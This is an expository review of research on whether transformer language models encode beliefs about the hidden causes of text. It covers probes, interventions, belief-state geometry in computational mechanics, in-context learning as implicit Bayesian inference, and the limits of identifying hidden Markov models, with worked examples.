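# Whether Language Models Trained by Gradient Descent Encode Beliefs About the Causes of Their Input

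## What the question asks and how it is studied

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. During its basic training the network receives only tokens, but many of the causes of a text never appear in it. For example, a product review depends on whether the writer liked the product, and a report of a chess game depends on the position on the board. The question is whether networks that learn from text alone come to compute estimates of such hidden causes (statisticians call them latent variables), and whether those estimates count as beliefs.

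Opinions differ on whether neural networks superficially mimic their training data or build "world models" of the processes behind it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe both views and report watching heated arguments in which it was unclear what the parties disagreed about, so the terms need careful definition.

### Training and prediction

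In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a passage. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Engineers feed the network the opening of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and slightly adjust the network's numerical parameters, or weights, to make that token more probable. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Most commercial models then go through fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust the parameters further using people's ratings of whole answers.

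Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, sets out the arithmetic. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i),

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary, q(i) is the probability that the network gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. Every term but one vanishes, so the loss is simply −log q for the actual token. If the network gave "Louisiana" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it. The formula has no term for a writer, a fact or a hidden state. If a network comes to compute an estimate of one, training shaped that computation only through its effect on token predictions.

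Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of methods for studying networks from within, both parts add their results to the list and leave what was there in place. After layer ℓ the list is therefore

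h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to ℓ,

with h(0) as the embedding. This running sum is the residual stream. The numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position are its activations. The prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's activations at the last position, so whatever earlier words contribute to the prediction has to reach that place by the end.

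### Weights and activations

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes its activations afresh for each text, so the two can carry different information. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why good prediction needs both. A predictor has to learn how the process that produces the tokens works and infer what state that process is in now.

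One of their examples is a program that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. A reader who knows this rule but starts at an unknown point still has to work out where the program is in the cycle. If the reader sees two 0s in a row, the first must be the random bit and the second the fixed 0, so a 1 comes next. After a 1 and then a 0, two places in the cycle remain equally likely. In a trained network, the rule would be stored in the weights and the current estimate of the program's place in the activations.

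Other researchers make the same distinction in different terms. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) contrasts "parametric memory", stored in the weights, with "activation memory", which holds information from the current text. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes an experimental set-up that needs both. A single table of token-to-token transition probabilities applies to all the training data, so the weights can store it. But the network must use the current sequence alone to estimate how strongly each preceding token counts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that large models acquire a set of latent concepts in pre-training, and that a prompt then makes some of them more probable than others.

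The word "belief" could refer to knowledge that a model carries from one conversation to the next, such as that Paris is in France, or to an estimate that exists only while the model processes a prompt, such as who wrote it. Most of the research on hidden causes concerns the second kind, although these estimates depend on standing knowledge in the weights.

### Generators, worlds and writers

In the most controlled studies, the hidden cause is the state of a formal generator, a program that experimenters write to produce token sequences. The program with the random bit is an example of a hidden Markov model, a generator that moves at random among unseen states and emits tokens. Since the experimenters know exactly how the generator works, they can compute the best possible estimate of its state after every token and compare a network's activations with that estimate.

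In other work, the hidden cause is the state of a world that the text describes. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studies text about a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each training example gives the starting grid, the final grid, and the six to ten commands that lead from one to the other. The text never includes the grids in between, but knowing them would help with prediction. For example, if the robot is one square short of its goal before the last command, that command is probably "move". Jin and Rinard also point out that several sets of rules for what the commands do may fit the same training text, and that these can imply different intermediate grids. The text then does not determine which hidden states are the true ones.

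The third kind of cause is the writer, or more broadly the situation that produced the text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors accept one set of statements, type B authors accept another, and type O authors accept both sets, even though some of the statements contradict each other. Each article has a single author and doesn't state that author's type. To predict an article's later statements well, a network must infer the author's type from the earlier ones.

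A writer's beliefs about the world can be wrong. A mistaken witness, for example, writes a report that fits their beliefs but misdescribes the events. A model could in principle track the witness's beliefs, the actual events, or both.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) distinguishes three senses of "cause" in this literature. Within-model causality is the effect of one part of a network's computation on another, such as the effect of an attention output on the final prediction. Behind-data causality concerns the processes outside the network that produced its data, when the network represents and uses them. Represented causality is what a text describes. A model that correctly answers whether smoking causes cancer handles causal information in this sense, but it need not track anything about where the question came from.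 The question about hidden causes concerns behind-data causality, though much of the evidence comes from within-model experiments. Mohammadpour and Franke object that some earlier designs conflated the two. For example, when each token depends on the token a fixed number of places back, an attention pattern that links those places matches the true process by design.

### One hidden cause and two effects

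In a simple example of tracking a hidden cause, a reader observes two effects and has to estimate their common cause. The cause is positive or negative with equal probability. Each effect is also positive or negative and, given the cause, matches it with probability 0.8, independently of the other effect. Mohammadpour and Franke trained their transformers on problems of this form.

Suppose the first effect is positive. A positive cause would produce this with probability 0.8 and a negative cause with probability 0.2. The two causes were initially equally likely, so by Bayes's rule the cause is now positive with probability 0.8. If the second effect is also positive, a positive cause would produce both effects with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a negative cause with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the probability that the cause is positive rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941. If the second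 effect is negative, each cause would produce the two effects with probability 0.16, and the probability that the cause is positive returns to 0.5. The resulting distribution over causes is called the posterior.

The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the cause is positive to the probability that it is negative. Each positive effect adds log(0.8/0.2), about 1.386, to the log-odds, and each negative effect subtracts the same amount.

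| Effects observed | Odds, positive to negative | Log-odds | Probability that the cause is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| one positive | 4 to 1 | 1.386 | 0.8 |
| two positive | 16 to 1 | 2.773 | 0.941 |
| one positive, one negative | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A language model has to predict tokens, and an estimate of the cause is useful to it only because it improves those predictions. Before any observation, the second effect is positive with probability 0.5. After a positive first effect, the cause is positive with probability 0.8, and a positive cause produces a positive second effect with probability 0.8. The cause is negative with probability 0.2, and a negative cause produces a positive second effect with probability 0.2. The second effect is therefore positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The first effect has no causal influence on the second,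 so it changes the prediction only by providing evidence about the cause. If the cause is already known to be positive, the probability is 0.8 regardless of the first effect.

Mohammadpour and Franke write this link as

tanh(Λ₂/2) = (2p − 1) tanh(Λ/2),

where Λ is the log-odds of the cause, Λ₂ the log-odds of the second effect, and p the probability of a match. The function tanh(Λ/2) is only another way of writing twice the probability minus one. With p = 0.8 and one positive effect, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68 as before. The equation is useful because it ties two predictions together. If some internal state of a network works as an estimate of the cause, then changing that state should shift the predictions of the cause and of the second effect by matching amounts.

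How a network arrived at the figure 0.68 cannot be determined from the figure alone. A network that stored only the association that a positive first effect precedes a positive second one 68% of the time would give the same output. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every next board in noughts and crosses perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Much of the research therefore examines the inside of the network.

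### Probes

The most common tool is the probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen variable from activations. Experimenters run a language model on many texts whose hidden cause they know, record the activations at some layer, and fit the probe to them without changing the language model. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. If the variable is categorical, it then converts the result into probabilities. If the probe does well on new texts, the variable is decodable from the activations. Andreas trained an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 articles from the toy encyclopedia. A linear probe recovered the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy on articles not used to fit the probe.

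A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success may come from its own training rather than from the model. To test for this, experimenters shuffle the labels among the texts at random and fit the probe again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports such a test on thirteen language models, with probes that sorted the evidence in a prompt into three classes. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the true labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, about what guessing would give. Testing on held-out data also guards against memorisation. Shai and colleagues fitted their map from activations to generator states on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the other 80%.

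Neither control shows that training put the information there. The variable may be easy to read from the words themselves, in which case almost any network that processes them will pass it along. Researchers can check for this by probing an untrained network of the same design. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports this test on a transformer that designs molecules. The untrained copy's probe scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property; for drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had taught it something that the probes did not detect. Belinkov (2021) had already warned in *Probing Classifiers* that probes can decode a good deal even from random features. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a further baseline that predicts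 the variable from the surface text, without using the network's activations.

Li and colleagues turn these precautions into definitions. They count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if no such function could extract it from the output either. Simplicity matters because, according to a result cited by Barez and colleagues, a sufficiently complicated mapping can be used to find nearly any structure in a network with random weights. Most researchers prefer linear probes for this reason.

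### Interventions

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is present. Li and colleagues imagine activations with two separate parts, where one contains a perfect model of the world and the later layers use only the other. A probe would find the world model even though it has no effect on the network's output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports something similar in practice, with networks encoding properties of sentences that their task gave them no reason to use.

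Experimenters test whether a network uses a state by changing the state and watching the output. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

- **Removal** deletes the component of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. If performance drops, the network was relying on something in that component.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of a chosen direction, often the difference between the average activations for two classes of text.
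- **Patching** copies part of the activations from a run on one text into a run on another.

Andreas set the initial state of the encyclopedia network to the average state for type A articles, and the network then produced type A statements 89% of the time. An effect can count even if it is only partial. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier network, trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked the writer's sentiment. When researchers fixed that unit at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote positive ones, although the unit did not determine the next character.

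Interventions need controls, because pushing a network's activations hard enough in any direction will change its output. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for comparing the edit with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target, and for evidence that the edit leaves unrelated information unchanged. If removing information has no effect, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. If steering works, the edit may have disturbed several features at once or opened a route to the output that the network does not normally use. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a state has influence, but it does not fully explain the mechanism.

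### Three senses of "belief"

In the theory of prediction, a belief state is an ideal observer's posterior probability distribution over a generator's hidden states, given the tokens so far. The 0.941 in the worked example is a belief in this sense, and the term implies nothing about minds. When Shai and colleagues write that a transformer represents belief states, they mean that its activations encode such distributions.

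Herrmann and Levinstein use "belief-like" differently, for an internal representation that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that meets four requirements to some degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring belief from the outside don't work on language models. An economist can learn how confident a person is by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings, and nobody knows whether it would care about them.

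Belief can also mean the everyday attitude that people cite to explain behavior. For example, they say a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Such explanations worked long before anyone could inspect a brain, and many philosophical accounts of belief require no particular internal representation.

A network might have beliefs in one of these senses and lack them in another. In all three senses, it also matters whose belief is at issue. Andreas argues that we should not expect a model trained on text by people who contradict one another to hold, as a whole, any belief about the disputed statements. It may instead contain an estimate of what the writer of the current text believes.

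## What training to predict text should lead a model to infer

The theoretical reasons to expect a language model to track hidden causes come mostly from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how well an observer can predict a process and how much the observer must remember to do so. An observer can treat two histories as the same if they lead to the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that grouping histories this way gives the smallest memory that still allows accurate prediction.

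Shai and colleagues, who applied these ideas to transformers, treat text as the output of a hidden Markov model. This assumption doesn't rule out any distribution over token sequences, because a hidden Markov model with enough states, possibly infinitely many, can reproduce all of them. For example, the hidden state for strings of matched brackets could be the number of brackets still open.

### How an ideal observer updates

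Suppose an observer knows exactly how a generator works but cannot see which state it is in. The observer's belief is a row of numbers, η, with one probability for each hidden state. When a token x arrives, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

T(x) is a square table of probabilities for the token x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a generator in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying η by T(x) gives, for each state j, the probability that the generator emits x and ends up in j. The **1** is a column of ones, so ηT(x)**1** adds these probabilities to give the total probability of x. Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula is Bayes's rule with an extra step to account for the generator's move to a new state.

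The program that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit shows how this works. Shai and colleagues call it the Zero-One-Random process. It has three states: S0, where it is about to print the fixed 0; S1, where it is about to print the fixed 1; and SR, where it is about to print the random bit. If the current belief in S0, S1 and SR is (a, b, c), the formula gives

after a 0: (c/2, a, 0) / (a + c/2)

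after a 1: (c/2, 0, b) / (b + c/2).

An observer who starts at an unknown point assigns each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, the formula gives (1/6, 0, 1/3) divided by 1/2, or (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is 0, it gives (1/3, 1/3, 0) divided by 2/3, or (1/2, 1/2, 0). The table lists every belief the observer can reach.

| Tokens seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability that the next token is 0 |
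|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "1, 0" the observer gives S0 and S1 equal probability, while after "0, 1" the observer is certain the state is SR. In both cases the next token is 0 with probability one half, just as it was at the start, but the forecasts differ once that 0 arrives. If a 0 follows "1, 0", it must be the fixed 0, so a 1 comes next. If a 0 follows "0, 1", it is the random bit, so the fixed 0 comes next. An observer who remembered only the forecast of one half could not tell these cases apart, so a belief state holds more than the next-token forecast.

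The mixed-state presentation is the full set of belief states and the transitions between them that each token causes. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state. The theory therefore predicts a specific geometric arrangement of these points, which experimenters can look for in a network's activations.

### Why predicting is harder than generating

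The Zero-One-Random program has three states, but an observer needs seven because it must also represent uncertainty about which state the program is in. That uncertainty ends after at most three tokens.

Information theory makes the comparison precise. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) gives the inequality

E ≤ C_g ≤ C_μ,

where E is the information about the future that an observer can obtain from the past, C_g is the least information that a generator must store, and C_μ is the information that a predictor must store. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017) calculates C_g exactly for some simple processes, which is difficult in general because it requires a search over a high-dimensional space of possible generators.

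The two memory requirements can differ greatly. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) considers generators with only two hidden states, and machines that must reproduce the generators' output while updating their own memory from the emitted tokens alone. Except in degenerate cases, such a machine needs memory that grows in proportion to log T to maintain a fixed accuracy over T tokens.

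It may seem odd that training on the next token should require any of this. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) argues that a perfect next-token predictor should represent a "predictive sufficient" statistic, meaning a summary s of the text for which

p(next token | text) = p(next token | s).

On its own this condition is weak. In the Zero-One-Random process, the bare forecast of one half satisfies it after "1, 0".

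The stronger argument concerns recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward only a summary of what they have read. If such a network summarized "1, 0" and "0, 1" in the same way, it would predict less accurately at the next step. According to Shai and colleagues, a corollary proved by Shalizi and Crutchfield implies that a recurrent network that predicts the next token as well as possible must keep all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future.

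### Whether a transformer has to carry a belief

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens at every position, so after reading "1, 0" it can output a probability of one half without recording why. If the next token is 0, it can then work out from "1, 0, 0" that a 1 comes next. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that some next-token predictors compute their output from activations that are not a belief state, and that training a model to predict several tokens at once does not remove the problem.

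*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) identifies an extra condition that guarantees a belief state. The network must predict the next token correctly, and its final activations at one position, combined with the next token, must be enough to predict its final activations at the next position. One could then generate the rest of the text by repeatedly drawing a token from the network's prediction and calculating the next activations. The activations at the starting position must therefore contain everything about the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds this requirement to its training objective because ordinary training doesn't inherently push a transformer to compress the past.

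Even this guarantee does not require an explicit posterior over causes. Teoh and colleagues define a belief state as any summary of the text that is as good as the whole text for predicting what follows, and a complete copy of the text meets that definition.

There is still a practical reason to expect compression. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) describes the Even process, which generates 0s and 1s so that the number of 1s between any two 0s is always even. To know whether a 1 must come next, a network that relies on lookup has to count the 1s since the last 0, which may be a long way back. A network that keeps a running belief only has to track whether the count is odd or even. When lookup requires this much computation, a network with limited capacity does better with a compact state, although this argument doesn't prove that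 training will find one.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the result for recurrent networks applies much less directly to transformers. They offer a weaker hypothesis, that the layers at each position must together contain the necessary information, even if the last layer alone does not. The theory also doesn't require this information to be readable by a linear probe. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their test processes perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

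Attention also limits how a transformer can update. The formula for η′ handles tokens one after another, while attention adds contributions from many positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the update under this restriction. The result is a partial form of Bayesian inference that a network can carry out in parallel, and it predicts a different geometry for the network's representations than the full update does.

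### In-context learning as inference about a concept

The hidden cause may also be something that stays fixed for a whole document, such as its topic or format. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

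In their account, each training document has a latent concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model that then produces the tokens. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly must average over the possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

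where the sum runs over all concepts. As the prompt gains examples, the posterior p(concept | prompt) can concentrate on the concept that they share, and the prediction then follows that concept.

Prompts don't look like training documents. In a biography, a person's nationality might be followed by their occupation, while in a prompt made of examples it might be followed by another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that inference still succeeds if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples can provide against it. Suppose each example is four times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each join favours the rival by a factor of at most two. Each example then at least doubles the odds of the right concept, so ten examples raise them more than a thousandfold. If a join could favour the rival by a factor of five,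 success would no longer be guaranteed. When the condition holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training. In a small artificial dataset that Xie and colleagues built to match the theory, in-context learning failed for concepts missing from the training data. More importantly for the question of beliefs, the theorem describes the model's predictions, not how the model computes them. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several later Bayesian accounts, including one that drops some of the restrictive assumptions.

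Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a simpler argument. The lowest possible loss at each position equals the uncertainty about the next token given everything before it. If the statistics of the text do not change with position, this uncertainty cannot increase as the context grows. A well-trained model's predictions must therefore improve, on average, wherever the added context is informative.

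On a particular text, the same kind of inference can make predictions temporarily worse. Simplex, the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, gives the example of 29 coins whose chances of heads run in equal steps from 1/30 to 29/30. An observer who doesn't know which coin is in use starts with a forecast of one half. After one head, the coins that favour heads become more probable, and the forecast for another head rises to about 0.66. If the coin is in fact fair, the observer's expected loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.07 bits, and falls back only as the observer learns from more tosses which coin it is. This temporary rise is a useful sign of inference about a source, because a model that had learned only about the fair coin would not show it.

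Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to get from a model's predictions to its activations. A language model turns its final activations f(x) for a text x into token probabilities by a fixed formula. If hidden concepts c produced the text, those probabilities must also equal the sum over c of p(next token | c) × p(c | x). Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms leads, under certain conditions, to

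f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) is the list of log-probabilities of all the possible combinations of concepts, A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant list of numbers. The activations would then be a linear function of the log-posterior.

The guarantee holds only if the model predicts perfectly and the text almost completely determines the concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves a similar theorem, in which exact recovery requires that no uncertainty about the concepts remain. The guarantee is therefore weakest for ambiguous text, where a graded belief would be most useful. Twenty yes-or-no concepts also have more than a million combinations, far more than the number of activations at a typical layer, so the matrix A can map different posteriors to the same activations.

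### What gradient descent learns

The results so far concern perfect predictors and do not show whether training produces one. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove that it does in one setting. Each position in their sequences has at most one "parent" among the earlier positions, and its token depends on the parent's token through a table of transition probabilities. The graph linking positions to their parents is the same for every sequence, but the table changes. To predict well, a network has to learn the graph during training and estimate the table from the current sequence.

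The proof follows the first attention layer, which starts with equal attention to all earlier positions. Nichani and colleagues show that gradient descent increases a position's attention to its parent in proportion, apart from a small error, to the mutual information between their tokens. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it can only shrink along a chain. For example, if each token in a chain of binary tokens matches its parent with probability 0.8, the measure used in the proof is 0.36 between a token and its parent and 0.13 between a token and its grandparent. Attention to the parent therefore grows fastest, until the attention pattern matches the graph. The second layer then finds earlier tokens whose parent has the same value as the last token in the sequence and averages them to estimate the transition probabilities that the network needs.

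This is stronger than showing that a suitable network exists, because it explains why gradient descent finds it. However, the proof covers only a simplified two-layer transformer trained one layer at a time on unlimited data. For graphs in which a position has several parents, Nichani and colleagues report experiments but no proof about training. The network is not given the graph, but every variable in the graph is a visible token, and a parent always comes before its child, so token order gives the direction of each link.

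Gradient descent generally favours inference about a cause only as far as it lowers the loss. When two effects each match a common cause with probability 0.8, knowing the first reduces the uncertainty about the second by only about 0.1 bits, from 1 bit to about 0.90. If such a pair occurred once in every thousand tokens, using the first effect to predict the second would lower the loss by an average of only about 0.0001 bits per token. A model could therefore come very close to the lowest possible loss without learning this relationship.

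The experiments by Xie and colleagues show that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its in-context accuracy. On one version of their dataset, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on unseen documents and an in-context accuracy of about 85%. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but an accuracy of about 96%. Reordering the same four examples changed the transformers' accuracy by 10 to 40%, although the examples were generated independently and their order carried little information about the concept.

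A model's size also limits the beliefs it can hold. Shai and colleagues estimate that a model with the lowest possible loss needs at least as many dimensions in its residual stream as the smallest generator of its data has states. A generator of natural language, or even of a board game, would have far too many states, so a real model could at most hold a compressed version of the ideal belief.

### Different generators of the same text

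Even a perfect predictor with unlimited data may be unable to identify the true hidden cause. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) calls two hidden Markov models "output equivalent" if they give every possible string of tokens the same probability. No amount of text can show which of two equivalent models produced it. Hayashi (2018) notes in *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* that in practice we have to treat them as the same.

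A four-state program can also generate the Zero-One-Random process. It replaces SR with one state that always prints 0 and another that always prints 1, and moves to either with equal probability after printing the fixed 1. The original program generates its random bit when it prints it, while the new one does so a step earlier. After "0, 1", an observer of the original program is certain of its state and an observer of the new one is evenly divided between two states, but both make the same predictions about all later output.

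How common this problem is depends on the kind of generator. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under conditions that rule out redundant states, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines a hidden Markov model except for the names of its states. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) studies generators in which two hidden states produce the same distribution of outputs and differ only in what tends to follow them. If every transition between states is possible, each such generator has infinitely many equivalents.

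Shai and colleagues respond that every process has a standard description in terms of the probabilities of its possible futures, and that networks should learn the states of the smallest corresponding generator. This explains how a network could arrive at one answer, but the smallest generator need not be the one that produced the data. If the four-state program produced the text, its early choice of the random bit was a real hidden event, but representing that choice would not improve a network's predictions.

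### Cause, effect and common cause

The same difficulty affects the direction of causation. Suppose a body of text reports two variables, X and Y, each positive half the time, and they agree in 68% of cases. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or a hidden common cause might produce both, with each independently matching it 80% of the time. Unless someone intervenes on X or Y, all three arrangements give the same frequencies: both positive in 34% of cases, both negative in 34%, and each kind of disagreement in 16%.

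| Arrangement | Probability that Y is positive after seeing that X is positive | Probability that Y is positive after making X positive |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Y causes X | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| A hidden cause produces both | 0.68 | 0.5 |

A model trained only on these reports can predict Y from X perfectly well without favouring any of the three.

With more variables, observations can sometimes rule out a causal direction. If rain and a sprinkler are independent and both wet a lawn, they are unrelated overall but become related once we look only at days when the lawn is wet. Barring coincidence, this pattern implies that the wet lawn causes neither of them. It still allows for an unseen variable that affects both the rain and the lawn. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed the general theory of such inferences in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), and Richardson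 and Spirtes later introduced ancestral graphs to represent systems with unobserved variables. *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (Ali, Richardson and Spirtes, 2009) gives a method for deciding when two of these graphs imply the same pattern of dependence and independence. A graph may have several equivalents, and we cannot choose among them from the pattern alone.

How often two things occur together in text does not show which caused the other. The order of words does not settle this either, since a writer can mention a wet street before the rain that caused it. But text also contains other evidence about causes, such as reports of experiments and plain statements about what causes what.

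### Compact generators that are not classical

The smallest generator may not have hidden states in the ordinary sense. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) study the Bloch Walk, a process with four tokens. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can produce it, but a device with a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can. They also study the Moon process, which has no finite generator of either kind but has a three-dimensional description in a more general mathematical framework they call "post-quantum".

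Both descriptions use the same update formula, ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1), but the numbers in η and T(x) no longer have to be probabilities and may be negative. Only the probabilities calculated for actual token sequences must be valid. An ordinary computer can do this arithmetic, so a network doesn't need quantum hardware to use such a description. Riechers, Elliott and Shai report that trained networks encoded these compact vectors much more accurately than beliefs based on a classical approximation that looks back three tokens.

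In these cases η still determines the probability of every possible future, but it need not be a probability distribution over hidden states. If a classical machine with infinitely many states produced the tokens, a network could predict them perfectly using a few numbers that do not correspond to any of the machine's states.

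## Transformers trained on hidden Markov models

Shai and colleagues first tested this theory on transformers in 2024, using generators for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs exactly. Most later experiments reuse their generators or their method.

### The Mess3 process

Their main generator, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a token, and the most likely token is different for each state. In state A, for example, it emits A with probability 0.85 and B or C with probability 0.075 each. A single B among several As may mean that the process has moved to state B, or that it is still in state A and has emitted a less likely token.

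An observer who has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of 1/3. Seeing one A changes the probabilities of states A, B and C to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), by the update formula given earlier. A second A raises the probability of state A to 0.975, while a B instead gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Each of the three tokens squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs towards one corner, in the same way at every step. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself. This shape is a demanding prediction because nothing in the token sequences looks like it.

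Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3. It had four layers with one attention head each, 64 activations per position in the residual stream, and room for ten tokens of context. They then ran it on every possible sequence, recorded the activations after the last layer, and used ordinary linear regression to fit

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of 64 activations, b is the ideal belief, W is a matrix and c is a constant list of numbers. Since the three probabilities in b add up to one, the fit amounts to choosing a flat, two-dimensional slice through the 64-dimensional space. On that slice, the activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

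W contains 192 adjustable numbers, so the fractal could have come from the fitting. To check, Shai and colleagues repeated the analysis at several points during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved. They also tested the map on inputs left out of the fit, using a thousand random splits, and the error was similar to that of the full fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, keeping the same set of points, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal therefore depended on what the trained network computed for each sequence.

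Mess3 is a limited test of belief because its next-token probabilities have the same geometry as beliefs about its hidden states. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state A), and the same formula holds for B and C. A network that encoded only these three next-token probabilities would show the same fractal.

### The Random-Random-XOR process

Shai and colleagues used a second generator, Random-Random-XOR, to separate beliefs from forecasts. It has five hidden states and repeatedly outputs two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

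| Hidden state | Next token | Token after that |
|---|---|---|
| About to print the first random bit | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| First bit was 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | Same as the next token |
| First bit was 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | Opposite of the next token |
| XOR will be 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| XOR will be 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

An observer who is certain which of the first three states the process is in gives the same forecast for the next token, one half, whichever state it is. These states differ only in what comes after that token.

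An observer who joins at an unknown point also has to work out where the process is in its cycle. No two tokens are correlated, so the observer has to use combinations of at least three. After two 0s, for example, the next token is 0 with probability 2/3. There is a 1/3 chance that the XOR is due, in which case the next token must be 0, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The observer can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

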